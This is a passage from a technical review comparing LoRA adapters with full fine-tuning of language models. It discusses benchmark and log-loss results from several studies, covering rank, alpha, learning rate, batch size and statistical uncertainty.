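|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.161 | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.152 | 0.158 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.150 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.179 | 0.163 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.196 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.165 | 0.224 | 0.238 | 0.283 | 0.293 |

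Full fine-tuning was still improving at the end of training, while the rank-256 adapter gained almost nothing beyond the first 4 billion tokens and peaked at 0.203 on GSM8K. LoRA's improvement over the base model was 39% of full fine-tuning's. The rank-16 adapter's GSM8K score barely improved, even after 20 billion tokens.

### Results of supervised fine-tuning

The two methods came much closer when trained on questions and answers. After four epochs on Magicoder-Evol-Instruct, LoRA scored 0.358 on HumanEval at rank 16, 0.417 at rank 64 and 0.498 at rank 256. Full fine-tuning scored 0.470 at that point and peaked at 0.497 after eight epochs. LoRA therefore matched full fine-tuning at rank 256, but fell well short at the commonly used ranks of 16 and 64.

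That match depends partly on how one draws the answers. The HumanEval scores above come from a low sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers similar to one another. Biderman and colleagues also drew 256 more varied answers per problem and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n answers are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. They average this over all the problems. On this measure full fine-tuning beat the rank-256 adapter when k was small. The main text describes the two as equal from k = 64 upwards, while the appendix has full fine-tuning ahead at every k.

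The results for MetaMathQA show how much the length of training matters.

| Epochs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.447 | 0.528 | 0.580 | 0.578 | 0.569 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.527 | 0.588 | 0.624 | 0.624 | 0.595 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.557 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.634 | 0.594 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.604 | 0.641 | 0.642 | 0.619 | 0.599 |

LoRA and full fine-tuning nearly tied, with best scores of 0.634 and 0.642. But full fine-tuning reached 0.641 after two epochs, while LoRA needed eight to get close. After one epoch, the gap was 0.047 at rank 256 and 0.157 at rank 16. Many published comparisons stop after one epoch, so they measure learning speed as much as the level LoRA can eventually reach.

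Biderman and colleagues also trained on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad mixture of about 326,000 examples, because people more often use LoRA on data of this kind. The best GSM8K score was 0.335 for LoRA (rank 256, four epochs) and 0.324 for full fine-tuning (two epochs). The best MMLU scores were 0.509 for LoRA and 0.507 for full fine-tuning. On MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades 80 short conversations, every LoRA model came within one standard error of full fine-tuning. Rank 16 was enough to match full fine-tuning on MT-bench but reached only 0.280 on GSM8K. Ivison and colleagues had found a gap on the same mixture, perhaps because they used compressed weights or different training settings. Biderman and colleagues did not report HumanEval scores for these models, so the parity can't be assumed to extend to programming.

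They also used the programming questions to test which matrices need adapters. Adapters on attention alone did worse than adapters on the MLP alone, and adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters gave little further improvement. This agrees with Thinking Machines' kernel argument and Tan and colleagues' storage measurements.

### What changed between May and September 2024

The abstract of the May version stated that "in most settings, LoRA substantially underperforms full finetuning", and the revision limited this claim to "the standard low-rank settings". The table gives the best scores from each version.

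| Experiment | LoRA, May | Full, May | LoRA, September | Full, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.175 | 0.263 | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.187 | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.293 |
| Code, supervised | 0.407 | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Mathematics, supervised | 0.622 | 0.642 | 0.634 | 0.642 |

Between the May version and the revision, the full fine-tuning scores on code stayed the same and only the LoRA scores improved. In May, Biderman and colleagues had set alpha to 32 for code at every rank. The multiplier alpha/r, which scales the adapter's update, was therefore 2 at rank 16 but 0.125 at rank 256. For the revision, they set alpha to twice the rank, which keeps the multiplier at 2. They thank two outside readers, Daniel Han and Damjan Kalajdzievski, for pointing out how much the choice of alpha matters at high ranks.

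The revision also added adapters to the gate matrix, the one of the three MLP matrices that the May version had left out. The published scores do not fully separate the effects of the two changes, but two results suggest that alpha accounts for most of the improvement. In a separate test at rank 256 on the programming questions, an alpha of 512 beat 256 and 32 at every learning rate tried. And in continued pretraining on mathematics, where the May runs already used an alpha of twice the rank, LoRA's score rose only from 0.187 at 8.6 billion tokens in May to 0.196 at 8 billion in the revision, even though the revision added the gate matrices and changed the training schedule.

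In that mathematics experiment, the gap between the best scores widened in the revision. The May runs had stopped at 8.6 billion tokens, and the revision extended them to 20 billion, which helped full fine-tuning far more than LoRA.

In May the team concluded that which matrices were adapted mattered more than the rank, and called rank 16 a good choice. But in September they recommended rank 256 where memory allows, because ranks 16 to 64 tend to be too small for code. The fixed alpha had weakened the adapters as their rank rose, which hid most of the benefit of a higher rank.

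Better settings removed a gap of 0.09 in supervised training on code, and a little over half of the gap in continued pretraining on code. Other settings might reduce the remaining gap, particularly since LoRA and full fine-tuning used the same learning rate in the continued pretraining runs.

### Whether code is further from pretraining than mathematics

At the usual ranks, LoRA came closer to full fine-tuning on mathematics than on programming. After four epochs the rank-16 adapter was 0.112 behind full fine-tuning on code and 0.062 behind on mathematics, and at rank 64 the gaps were 0.053 and 0.018. Biderman and colleagues suggest this is because English mathematics problems resemble Llama-2's pretraining text more closely than code does. If so, the model would need to change less to learn mathematics.

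The results for raw text count against this explanation. OpenWebMath is almost entirely English, and training on it caused the least forgetting of the four datasets, which suggests that it was the closest to the pretraining data. It should therefore have produced the smallest gap, but full fine-tuning led the best adapter by 0.090 on OpenWebMath and by only 0.039 on Python code. These figures are not strictly comparable because the two tests have different scales, but comparing the amount of data each method needed avoids that problem and gives a similar answer. On code, LoRA's best result matched what full fine-tuning achieved with about a fifth of the tokens. On mathematics, LoRA's best result after 16 billion tokens was below what full fine-tuning achieved with 4 billion.

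The source of MetaMathQA may better explain the small gap on mathematics. Many of its examples are variations on GSM8K's training questions, so they closely match the test in style and difficulty and repeat much of each other's content. An adapter may need to learn only a familiar format and a limited set of solution patterns, whereas the programming questions cover more varied material.

In May the team had also suggested that GSM8K might be too easy to measure the university-level mathematics that a model might learn in fine-tuning. The later OpenWebMath results show that a large gap can appear on GSM8K, but an easy test might still fail to detect one after supervised training. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports results for Llama-2-7B on a harder test as well. Its models were trained for one epoch on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA or from a set of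 programming questions. The LoRA scores below are the best from a search over learning rates at rank 128.

| Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA as a share of full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 60.34 | 58.83 | 97% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 11.74 | 10.76 | 92% |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 39.27 | 36.50 | 93% |
| HumanEval | 32.30 | 28.70 | 89% |

LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by slightly more on MATH than on the easier GSM8K, and the gap on MATH was about the same as on MBPP. This gives some support to the idea that an easy test hides part of the gap. But the pattern is fragile, because when alpha was tuned instead of the learning rate, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on every test except GSM8K, where it was 0.4 points behind. If code were simply too far from the pretraining data for a rank-128 adapter to learn, changing alpha should not have closed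 the gap.

### How much one model and one run per setting can show

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of problems. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of that share is at most about √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The table applies these formulas to the revised results.

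| Comparison with full fine-tuning | Gap | Problems | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining, rank 256 (best scores) | 0.039 | 6 of 164 | 0.047 |
| Code, supervised, rank 16 (four epochs) | 0.112 | 18 of 164 | 0.054 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining, rank 256 (best scores) | 0.090 | 119 of 1,319 | 0.017 |
| Mathematics, supervised, rank 16 (four epochs) | 0.062 | 82 of 1,319 | 0.019 |
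| Mathematics, supervised, rank 256 (best scores) | 0.008 | 11 of 1,319 | 0.019 |

These standard errors are somewhat too large, because both models were tested on the same problems and a hard problem tends to be hard for both, but the two tests still clearly differ in precision. The gap in continued pretraining on mathematics is more than five standard errors, too large to be explained by which problems GSM8K happens to contain. The corresponding gap for code is less than one standard error. Other evidence supports the code gap, since full fine-tuning beat the rank-256 adapter at all eight durations and higher ranks generally did better. But the eight results are not independent, because the durations all branch from the same main run.

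The standard errors also leave out the variation between training runs. Two runs with the same settings but a different random order of examples can end with different scores, and measuring that variation requires repeated runs. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the methods over 15 runs each on a different task, recognising unsafe prompts. Full fine-tuning averaged 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%, with a 90% confidence interval for the difference of 1.17 to 2.95 points. Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. With only one run of each method, a researcher could have seen almost no gap or one much larger than the average.

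Repetition does not correct a poorly chosen learning rate, though. In the same study, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower on the validation data at its planned rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. LoRA's shortfall was larger than the whole measured gap between the two methods. Biderman and colleagues also found LoRA more sensitive to the learning rate in Llama-2-7B. No rate they tried other than the best one gave LoRA even 90% of its best score, while full fine-tuning reached 90% of its own best score at two or three rates.

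They also chose learning rates using HumanEval and GSM8K, the same tests used for the final results, and each best score is the highest across several training durations. Both practices raise both methods' scores a little. LoRA may have benefited more because it had three ranks to choose from.

It is less clear how far the findings extend to other models. Llama-2-7B could solve only 14.5% of GSM8K before fine-tuning, so the experiments tested whether a weak model can learn a great deal through a small adapter. Newer models are pretrained on far more mathematics and code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, scores 58.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning such a model may mostly bring out abilities it already has, which could require a smaller change to its weights. But people now train these models on long and difficult solutions, which could require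 a larger change.

### Newer models and harder tests

*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* also reports the most demanding recent comparison. The paper fine-tunes Qwen2.5-Math-7B for one epoch on 350,000 worked solutions in mathematics, programming and science, with texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Full fine-tuning used a single learning rate, and LoRA ran once at that rate and once at ten times that rate. All scores are percentages.

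| Test | Full | Rank 64, same rate | Rank 64, 10× rate | Rank 256, same rate | Rank 256, 10× rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.5 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 84.6 | 83.0 |
| AIME 2024 (hard competition problems) | 37.0 | 23.1 | 28.3 | 26.5 | 33.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.7 | 19.7 | 25.8 | 23.7 | 26.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 35.5 | 38.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 28.7 | 14.9 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 22.8 |

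No plain LoRA run beat full fine-tuning on any test, but the gap could vary widely between tests. The rank-64 adapter at the higher rate was half a point behind full fine-tuning on MATH-500 and almost nine points behind on AIME 2024, so the two models would have seemed equal on MATH-500 alone.

Programming had the largest gap, about six points even with the better of the two rank-256 runs. This fits the idea that LoRA does worse when the new domain is further from the model's earlier training, since Qwen2.5-Math specialises in mathematics. But each AIME exam has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and sampling 64 answers to each does not add more problems. Both rank-256 runs also did worse than the better rank-64 run on MATH-500, which suggests that two learning rates were not enough to find the best setting. A larger alpha reduced the average gap at rank 256 from 3.2 points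 to 1.2.

At a much lower rank, *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (2026) found a smaller but consistent gap. With Llama-3-8B and rank-8 adapters, full fine-tuning averaged 70.63 on six mathematics tests and LoRA averaged 67.51. The gap was 5.3 points on AddSub, a set of simple addition and subtraction problems, but only 1.4 on the harder GSM8K, so a harder test does not always produce a larger gap.

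Both of these papers propose modified versions of LoRA, as do many others that include such comparisons. Their authors want the modification to look good and have little reason to tune plain LoRA carefully. Llama-2-7B on GSM8K shows how far the baselines can differ:

| Study | Full fine-tuning | Plain LoRA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues, rank 16, best of five durations | 64.2 | 58.0 | 6.2 |
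| *Hidden Power*, rank 16, same learning rate as full | 60.3 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| *TLoRA* | 52.3 | 44.8 | 7.5 |

The last row comes from *TLoRA* (2026), which also proposes a modified LoRA. Scores for full fine-tuning alone differ by 12 points between the studies, which is larger than two of the three gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The 28.8-point gap arose when LoRA was restricted to the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and a search over learning rates raised the rank-16 score to 54.3. Gaps from different papers should therefore not be combined in a simple average.

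Wang (2025), in *GRPO and Reflection Reward for Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported an especially large difference. After training on 220,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 58.2% on MATH-500 with full fine-tuning and 42.2% with LoRA. The LoRA score was lower than the 45.4% the model had scored before this training. Low rank alone would not explain the drop, because an adapter that changed nothing would have kept the original score. A bad learning rate could explain it, but Wang reports neither the learning rate nor the LoRA rank.

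The kind of training signal may matter as well. In *SRPO* (2026), the model learns from its own attempts, with feedback on every token. A rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on AIME 2024. Full fine-tuning scored 73.3, so the difference is about 1.6 points, or half a problem. The paper contrasts this with a 13% shortfall after large-scale supervised training, a figure from earlier work by Thinking Machines, and suggests that the detailed feedback suits low-rank updates.

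Recent results on programming are more mixed than those on mathematics. *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025) found that the better method depended on the model. Full fine-tuning scored higher in five of six cases with a DeepSeek model, while LoRA scored higher in 11 of 12 with Llama and Gemma 2. The choice of training method changed the score by as much as 21.6 points, so the mixed results were not just chance differences between equally good methods.

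In *ChronoLLM* (2025), a study of code for physics simulations, full fine-tuning of Llama-3.3-70B did better than LoRA on all five reported measures. On the two that compare the model's code with a reference, full fine-tuning scored 0.82 and 0.69, and LoRA scored 0.77 and 0.64. On the other three, where a language model graded the code, LoRA scored lower than the model before fine-tuning. The paper nevertheless calls the two methods comparable, and says LoRA needed more trial and error.

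In *The Impact of Fine-tuning Large Language Models on Automated Program Repair* (2025), LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning in some bug-fixing experiments. A fix counted as plausible if the repaired program passed its tests. With CodeGen-2B, a model already specialised in code, LoRA produced 34 more plausible fixes than full fine-tuning on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs. One possible reason is that a large update adds little to a model that already has most of the necessary skill, and may erase some of that skill. The scores alone cannot confirm this, because a badly tuned run of full fine-tuning would produce the same result.

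## Loss measurements across model sizes, ranks and learning rates

Small tests such as HumanEval cannot reliably detect a gap of a few points, so some researchers compare LoRA and full fine-tuning by log loss instead. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, found almost no difference as long as the adapter had enough capacity. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) of Baseten, found that full fine-tuning matched or very slightly beat LoRA in every comparison. Baseten fine-tunes models for customers, so it has a commercial interest in fine-tuning, as does Thinking Machines.

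### What log loss shows and hides

Thinking Machines chose log loss because it gives clean curves and does not tie the results to one test. A benchmark records only whether each answer is correct. Log loss uses the probability of every token in every reference answer, so 1,000 answers of 500 tokens give 500,000 measurements instead of 1,000 (though neighbouring tokens are not independent). Log loss also reflects partial progress. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) explains that one of two wrong answers can be closer to the truth in probability, which affects the loss but not the score. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes a related argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that accuracy can appear to jump as models grow while the loss falls smoothly.

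Loss is measured in nats, and 0.69 nats make one bit. If LoRA's loss is 0.005 nats higher than that of full fine-tuning, the LoRA model gives the correct tokens about 0.5% less probability on average, in relative terms.

Log loss is an imperfect guide to accuracy because it averages over all tokens, and many tokens in a worked solution hardly affect whether the answer is right. A small gap per token can leave accuracy unchanged or, in long solutions, lower it substantially. Suppose LoRA's loss is 0.005 nats per token higher on solutions of 1,000 tokens, which adds up to 5 nats per solution. If the whole difference comes from wording, accuracy does not change. If a tenth of it falls on steps where a mistake ruins the answer, the chance of getting all those steps right is multiplied by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. It would fall from 60% to 36%, for example.

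Research on pretraining gives mixed evidence on how closely task scores follow loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes with the same data, tokenisation and architecture performed equally well on various tasks if they had the same pretraining loss. But some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold, so a small difference in loss near a threshold could have a large effect. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes later work in which loss corresponded to capability as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found that task scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases.

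Loss and accuracy can even move in opposite directions after fine-tuning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion weights and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. When they trained for more epochs on the same supervised data, accuracy often kept rising while the loss on unseen solutions got worse. The accuracy gain was partly misleading, because these models improved less in later reinforcement learning. In one set of runs, accuracy after supervised training explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning, and the loss on unseen solutions helped to predict the rest. Accuracy is therefore the more important measure for a model that will be used as it is, but the loss also matters if the model will be trained further.

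### How each rank follows full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on the instruction-following dataset Tulu3 and on part of the reasoning dataset OpenThoughts3. They used ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for each rank and for full fine-tuning. The learning rate stayed constant during each run.

Full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA produced nearly the same loss curve, with loss falling by about the same amount each time the number of steps doubled. Lower ranks followed this curve at first and then fell behind, the lowest ranks earliest. Thinking Machines interpret the point where an adapter falls behind as the point where it runs out of capacity. The adapter still improves after that, but more slowly, as did the rank-256 adapters that Biderman and colleagues trained on raw code.

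Baseten (2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on clinical note-writing. LoRA with ranks of 8 and above matched full fine-tuning at every dataset size, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples, or roughly 30 million output tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, the guide for users of its fine-tuning service, gives a rule of thumb based on the capacity argument. LoRA should do well in supervised training if the adapter has at least as many parameters as there are tokens in the example answers. The guide calls this "a very rough approximation".

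The curves cannot show whether the two methods reach exactly the same loss. For each rank, Thinking Machines plotted the lowest loss that any learning rate had reached at each step, so a single line can combine several runs. With a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, and Thinking Machines suggest that this may be random variation. Readers could easily miss differences of a few thousandths of a nat in such plots.

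### Large batches hurt LoRA more

Thinking Machines trained models on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 to test the effect of batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each change to its weights. At batch size 32, LoRA had slightly higher loss than full fine-tuning, and the gap shrank during training. At larger batch sizes, the gap persisted and grew with the batch size.

Because a higher rank did not help, Thinking Machines suspect that the cause is the product BA rather than a lack of capacity. The number of steps may also matter. One pass over 10,000 examples takes 313 steps at batch size 32 but only 39 at batch size 256. With very few steps, LoRA spends a larger share of its training in the slow initial phase, when B is still close to zero. A higher learning rate can partly compensate, and Thinking Machines have preliminary evidence that runs under about 100 steps need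 a higher rate than longer ones.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, tested how batch size affects accuracy. They trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA, tuned the learning rate for each batch size, and averaged GSM8K scores over three runs. Batch size alone changed accuracy by more than 10%, and the smallest batch was not always the best. The pattern was similar at ranks from 32 to 256, but large batches did less harm with larger datasets. They then fixed the number of steps at 200, which meant that larger batches also used more data, and accuracy rose with batch size up to a point. Some of the earlier harm therefore came from making too few updates.

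*Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found the same upper limit with another model. Gemma-3-1B reached about 20% on mathematics problems at batch sizes up to 128, but its best score fell at 256 and 512, even with a tuned learning rate. These two experiments did not include full fine-tuning, so they confirm that large batches can hurt LoRA but not that they hurt it more than full fine-tuning. In Thinking Machines' test, both methods did best with small batches, so users who can choose the batch size can avoid most of the penalty by keeping it small.

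### Adapters on attention alone

Biderman and colleagues found that adapters on attention alone did worse than adapters on the MLP. Attention matrices are smaller in total, so their adapters have fewer parameters at the same rank, which might have explained the difference. Thinking Machines tested this explanation with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Matrices with adapters | Rank | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
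| Attention only | 256 | 0.25 billion |
| MLP only | 128 | 0.24 billion |
| MLP only | 256 | 0.49 billion |
| Attention and MLP | 256 | 0.70 billion |

(The last row is less than the sum of its parts, probably because every set-up also has an adapter on the model's output layer, which would take about 0.03 billion parameters at rank 256.)

The attention-only adapter at rank 256 had a higher loss than the MLP-only adapter at rank 128, although they have almost the same number of parameters. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters gave no further improvement.

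Thinking Machines found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many alternative MLP blocks, or experts, and this one sends each token through only eight of them. Each expert had its own adapter, at an eighth of the nominal rank. Attention-only adapters also learned more slowly on a small part of OpenThoughts3, where capacity should not have been a problem, which fits the neural tangent kernel argument. The QLoRA experiments did find a benefit from adapting both the attention and MLP matrices, so adapting every matrix remains the safer choice.

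### Nine models and four customer datasets

O'Neill and colleagues trained nine models, six from the Qwen3 family (0.6 to 32 billion weights) and three from Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion). Their four datasets, labelled security, leasing, support and docs, came from real customer tasks. Baseten had worked with the customer to build an automatic evaluation for each task. A model produced the training examples by drafting each answer and revising it until it passed that evaluation. Every run trained for one epoch on 5,000 examples, and the adapters covered all matrices at rank 64 with an alpha of 32.

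Pairing the best LoRA run with the best full fine-tuning run for each model and dataset at two batch sizes gives 72 comparisons. Full fine-tuning had a loss at or below LoRA's in all of them. The comparisons are not independent because they share models and data, but chance is still very unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

The difference was small. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement that full fine-tuning made over the original model.

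| Model | Share of the improvement that LoRA achieved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% |

In a separate comparison with one fixed learning rate for each method, the average gap shrank from 0.008 nats at 0.6 billion weights to 0.003 at 32 billion. LoRA may come closer to full fine-tuning in larger models, but the trend is uncertain because the fixed rates affected the two methods unequally. Compared with each method's best rate, they raised the average loss by 0.0048 nats for full fine-tuning and only 0.0008 for LoRA. The difference between these increases is almost as large as the change in the gap. In a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion weights, the two methods differed by between 0.002 and 0.016 nats, so the gap did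 not keep shrinking on every dataset.

One way to judge the size of these gaps is by how much extra data LoRA would need to close them. When O'Neill and colleagues tripled the number of examples for LoRA, the loss fell by about 8% on the security data and 20% on the leasing data. By a rough calculation, those are drops of at least 0.03 and 0.06 nats, so LoRA would need at most about a third more examples to close a gap of 0.008 nats. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments on raw code, however, LoRA needed about five times as much data as full fine-tuning.

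O'Neill and colleagues also varied the rank on two models and two datasets. The table gives the loss relative to rank 64.

| Rank | Difference in loss from rank 64 (nats) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.006 to 0.010 higher |
| 16 | 0.003 to 0.006 higher |
| 32 | 0.001 to 0.003 higher |
| 128 | between 0.0008 lower and 0.0004 higher |

The gains levelled off near rank 64, so a shortage of rank probably does not explain why full fine-tuning was still slightly ahead. The low-rank results are also hard to explain by a lack of capacity. The answers in the leasing data total about 1.1 million tokens, while a rank-8 adapter on the smaller of the two models has more than 15 million parameters. By the *LoRA Primer*'s rule, rank 8 should have been ample. Either a low rank slows learning well before the adapter runs out of capacity, as Jang and colleagues saw, or the single learning rate in this test suited rank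 64 better than rank 8.

O'Neill and colleagues then checked whether a lower loss meant better answers. They had GPT-5.5 grade the answers from 224 runs with two 8-billion-weight models, using each customer's criteria. For a given model and training method, a lower loss usually went with a better grade. The rank correlation, which would be −1 if a lower loss always went with a better grade, ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model. Loss did not reliably predict grades across model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama had a lower loss than Qwen at the same size on some tasks but earned lower grades.

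These correlations do not show whether LoRA and full fine-tuning give equally good answers at the same loss. A direct comparison in the same study suggests that LoRA does no worse on these tasks. When the two methods were compared on the same model and task after the same number of epochs, LoRA's grades were at least as good as those of full fine-tuning, and clearly better on leasing. But the training answers had already passed the same evaluation, so the grades are not an independent measure of quality. With 200 test answers per task, a true difference of a few points would also be hard to detect. None of the four tasks tests mathematics or programming.

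### Why LoRA needs a higher learning rate

Both teams found that LoRA works best at a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines put the ratio at about 10, and a fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models gave 9.8. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* repeated part of the Thinking Machines set-up and also found a ratio of roughly 10 when alpha was small. O'Neill and colleagues found a median ratio of about 33. Both main studies set alpha to 32, so alpha does not explain the disagreement, but three other differences may.

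- **The grid of learning rates.** O'Neill and colleagues tried rates about a factor of 3 apart. Their best rates were usually 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of 33. If either optimum had landed one step closer to the other, the ratio would have been 10. The loss also changes little near the best rate, so small differences can decide which grid point wins.
- **The length of training.** Thinking Machines suggest a ratio of about 15 for short runs, because LoRA needs a higher rate while B is still small. With 5,000 examples, the runs in O'Neill and colleagues' comparisons had only 313 or 78 steps.
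- **The schedule.** Thinking Machines kept the rate constant, while O'Neill and colleagues gradually lowered it. When O'Neill and colleagues reran LoRA on Qwen3-8B with a constant rate, the loss at 0.001 rose by 0.045 nats on average, while at 0.0003 the two schedules were about equal. A constant schedule therefore seems to favour a lower rate for LoRA. If the best rate for full fine-tuning stayed at 0.00003, a LoRA rate of 0.0003 would give a ratio of 10, but they did not test full fine-tuning with a constant rate.

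The schedule changed LoRA's loss by several times the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, so comparing them under different schedules could easily reverse the result.

In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) offer a theory of the ratio. They replace Adam with a simpler rule that moves every trainable weight up or down by exactly the learning rate η. They ask how η must change with the model's width n and the rank r so that each step changes a layer's output by a similar amount.

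In full fine-tuning, each output entry is a sum over n inputs. An update moves each of the n weights by the learning rate η in a direction that reduces the loss, so the output entry changes by about nη. The learning rate therefore has to shrink in proportion to 1/n as models get wider.

In ordinary LoRA, the changes to A alter each of the r numbers it passes to B by about nη. The entries of B, which started at zero, are about η. Summing the r products of these and dividing by r gives an output change of about nη². To keep that change constant as n grows, η needs to shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the rank.

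The theory correctly predicts that rank hardly matters when the multiplier is proportional to 1/r. In Thinking Machines' experiments, the best rate changed by less than a factor of 2 between ranks 4 and 512. (If the multiplier stays constant as rank grows, as when alpha is twice the rank, Chen and colleagues predict that four times the rank requires half the learning rate. Their experiments broadly agree.)

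The predictions about width match the measurements less well. This theory predicts that the ratio between the two best rates grows with √n, so a model four times as wide should have twice the ratio. Thinking Machines found no such growth in their fit. Their own theoretical estimate, the width divided by twice alpha, gives 64 for a width of 4096 and an alpha of 32, far above the measured ratio of 10. O'Neill and colleagues found the same best LoRA rate for models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, but the rates they tested were a factor of 3 apart, which would hardly reveal a change as gradual as the theory predicts. Chen and colleagues derive their result for a single trained layer in the limit of very large width and rank, so it may not be accurate for real models.

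Chen and colleagues also found a version of LoRA that does not need a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. It starts with random numbers in B and zeros in A, and uses a multiplier of 1. The theory then gives the same 1/n rule as for full fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on Tulu3, the best rates for this version and for full fine-tuning coincided, and both were less than a tenth of the best rate for ordinary LoRA. The best rates also matched for most of the other models they tried, but not for RoBERTa-large. The high ratio therefore comes from LoRA's usual starting values and multiplier, not from low rank alone.

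Anyone who switches from full fine-tuning to ordinary LoRA without raising the learning rate will probably get poor results. Thinking Machines Lab describe this as a common mistake that leads people to conclude that LoRA works badly.

### How the small loss gap fits with the benchmark gap

Thinking Machines agree with Biderman and colleagues that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning when a dataset is too large for the adapter. The *LoRA Primer*'s rule shows how different the datasets are when applied to Llama-2-7B, where each unit of rank adds 2.5 million parameters.

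| Dataset | Tokens | Rank needed |
|---|---|---|
| Magicoder-Evol-Instruct (programming questions and answers) | 73 million | about 29 |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics questions and answers) | 103 million | about 41 |
| StarCoder-Python (raw code) | 20 billion | about 8,000 |

(The rule counts only the tokens in the answers, so the first two figures are somewhat too high.)

No adapter could satisfy the rule for the raw code, because the model's attention matrices have a maximum rank of 4096. The rule also fits most of the question-and-answer results. By the rule, rank 16 is too low for both question-and-answer datasets, and it was clearly behind full fine-tuning in Biderman and colleagues' experiments. Rank 64 is high enough, and its gaps after four epochs were only about one standard error.

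After one epoch on MetaMathQA, even rank-256 LoRA scored 4.7 points below full fine-tuning on GSM8K, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. Under Thinking Machines' account, the adapter should have learned as quickly as full fine-tuning, because it has six times as many parameters as the dataset has tokens.

Better tuning might have removed much of this gap. After a search over learning rates, the rank-128 adapter in *Hidden Power* was only 1.5 points behind, though it trained on a smaller part of the same data. The model's age could also matter, since Llama 3 and Qwen3 may need a smaller change than Llama-2-7B. The loss studies did not include Llama-2-7B, so they cannot separate these explanations.

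Using a recent model does not guarantee that LoRA will match full fine-tuning either. In *Hidden Power*, LoRA fell short with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, possibly because the adapter lacked capacity. A rank-256 adapter on that model has about 650 million parameters, so by the rule of thumb, the 350,000 training solutions would exceed its capacity if they averaged more than about 1,850 tokens. They probably did, because the training allowed texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

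A small loss gap can also affect accuracy more on long solutions, because the differences add up over thousands of tokens. In O'Neill and colleagues' data, answers averaged between about 130 and 3,000 tokens, depending on the task and model family. Their finding that LoRA achieves 98% of the improvement is good evidence for modest datasets with fairly short answers, but it does not show that LoRA would come as close in accuracy on long mathematical or programming solutions.

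## Re-evaluations of tuning and of modified versions of LoRA

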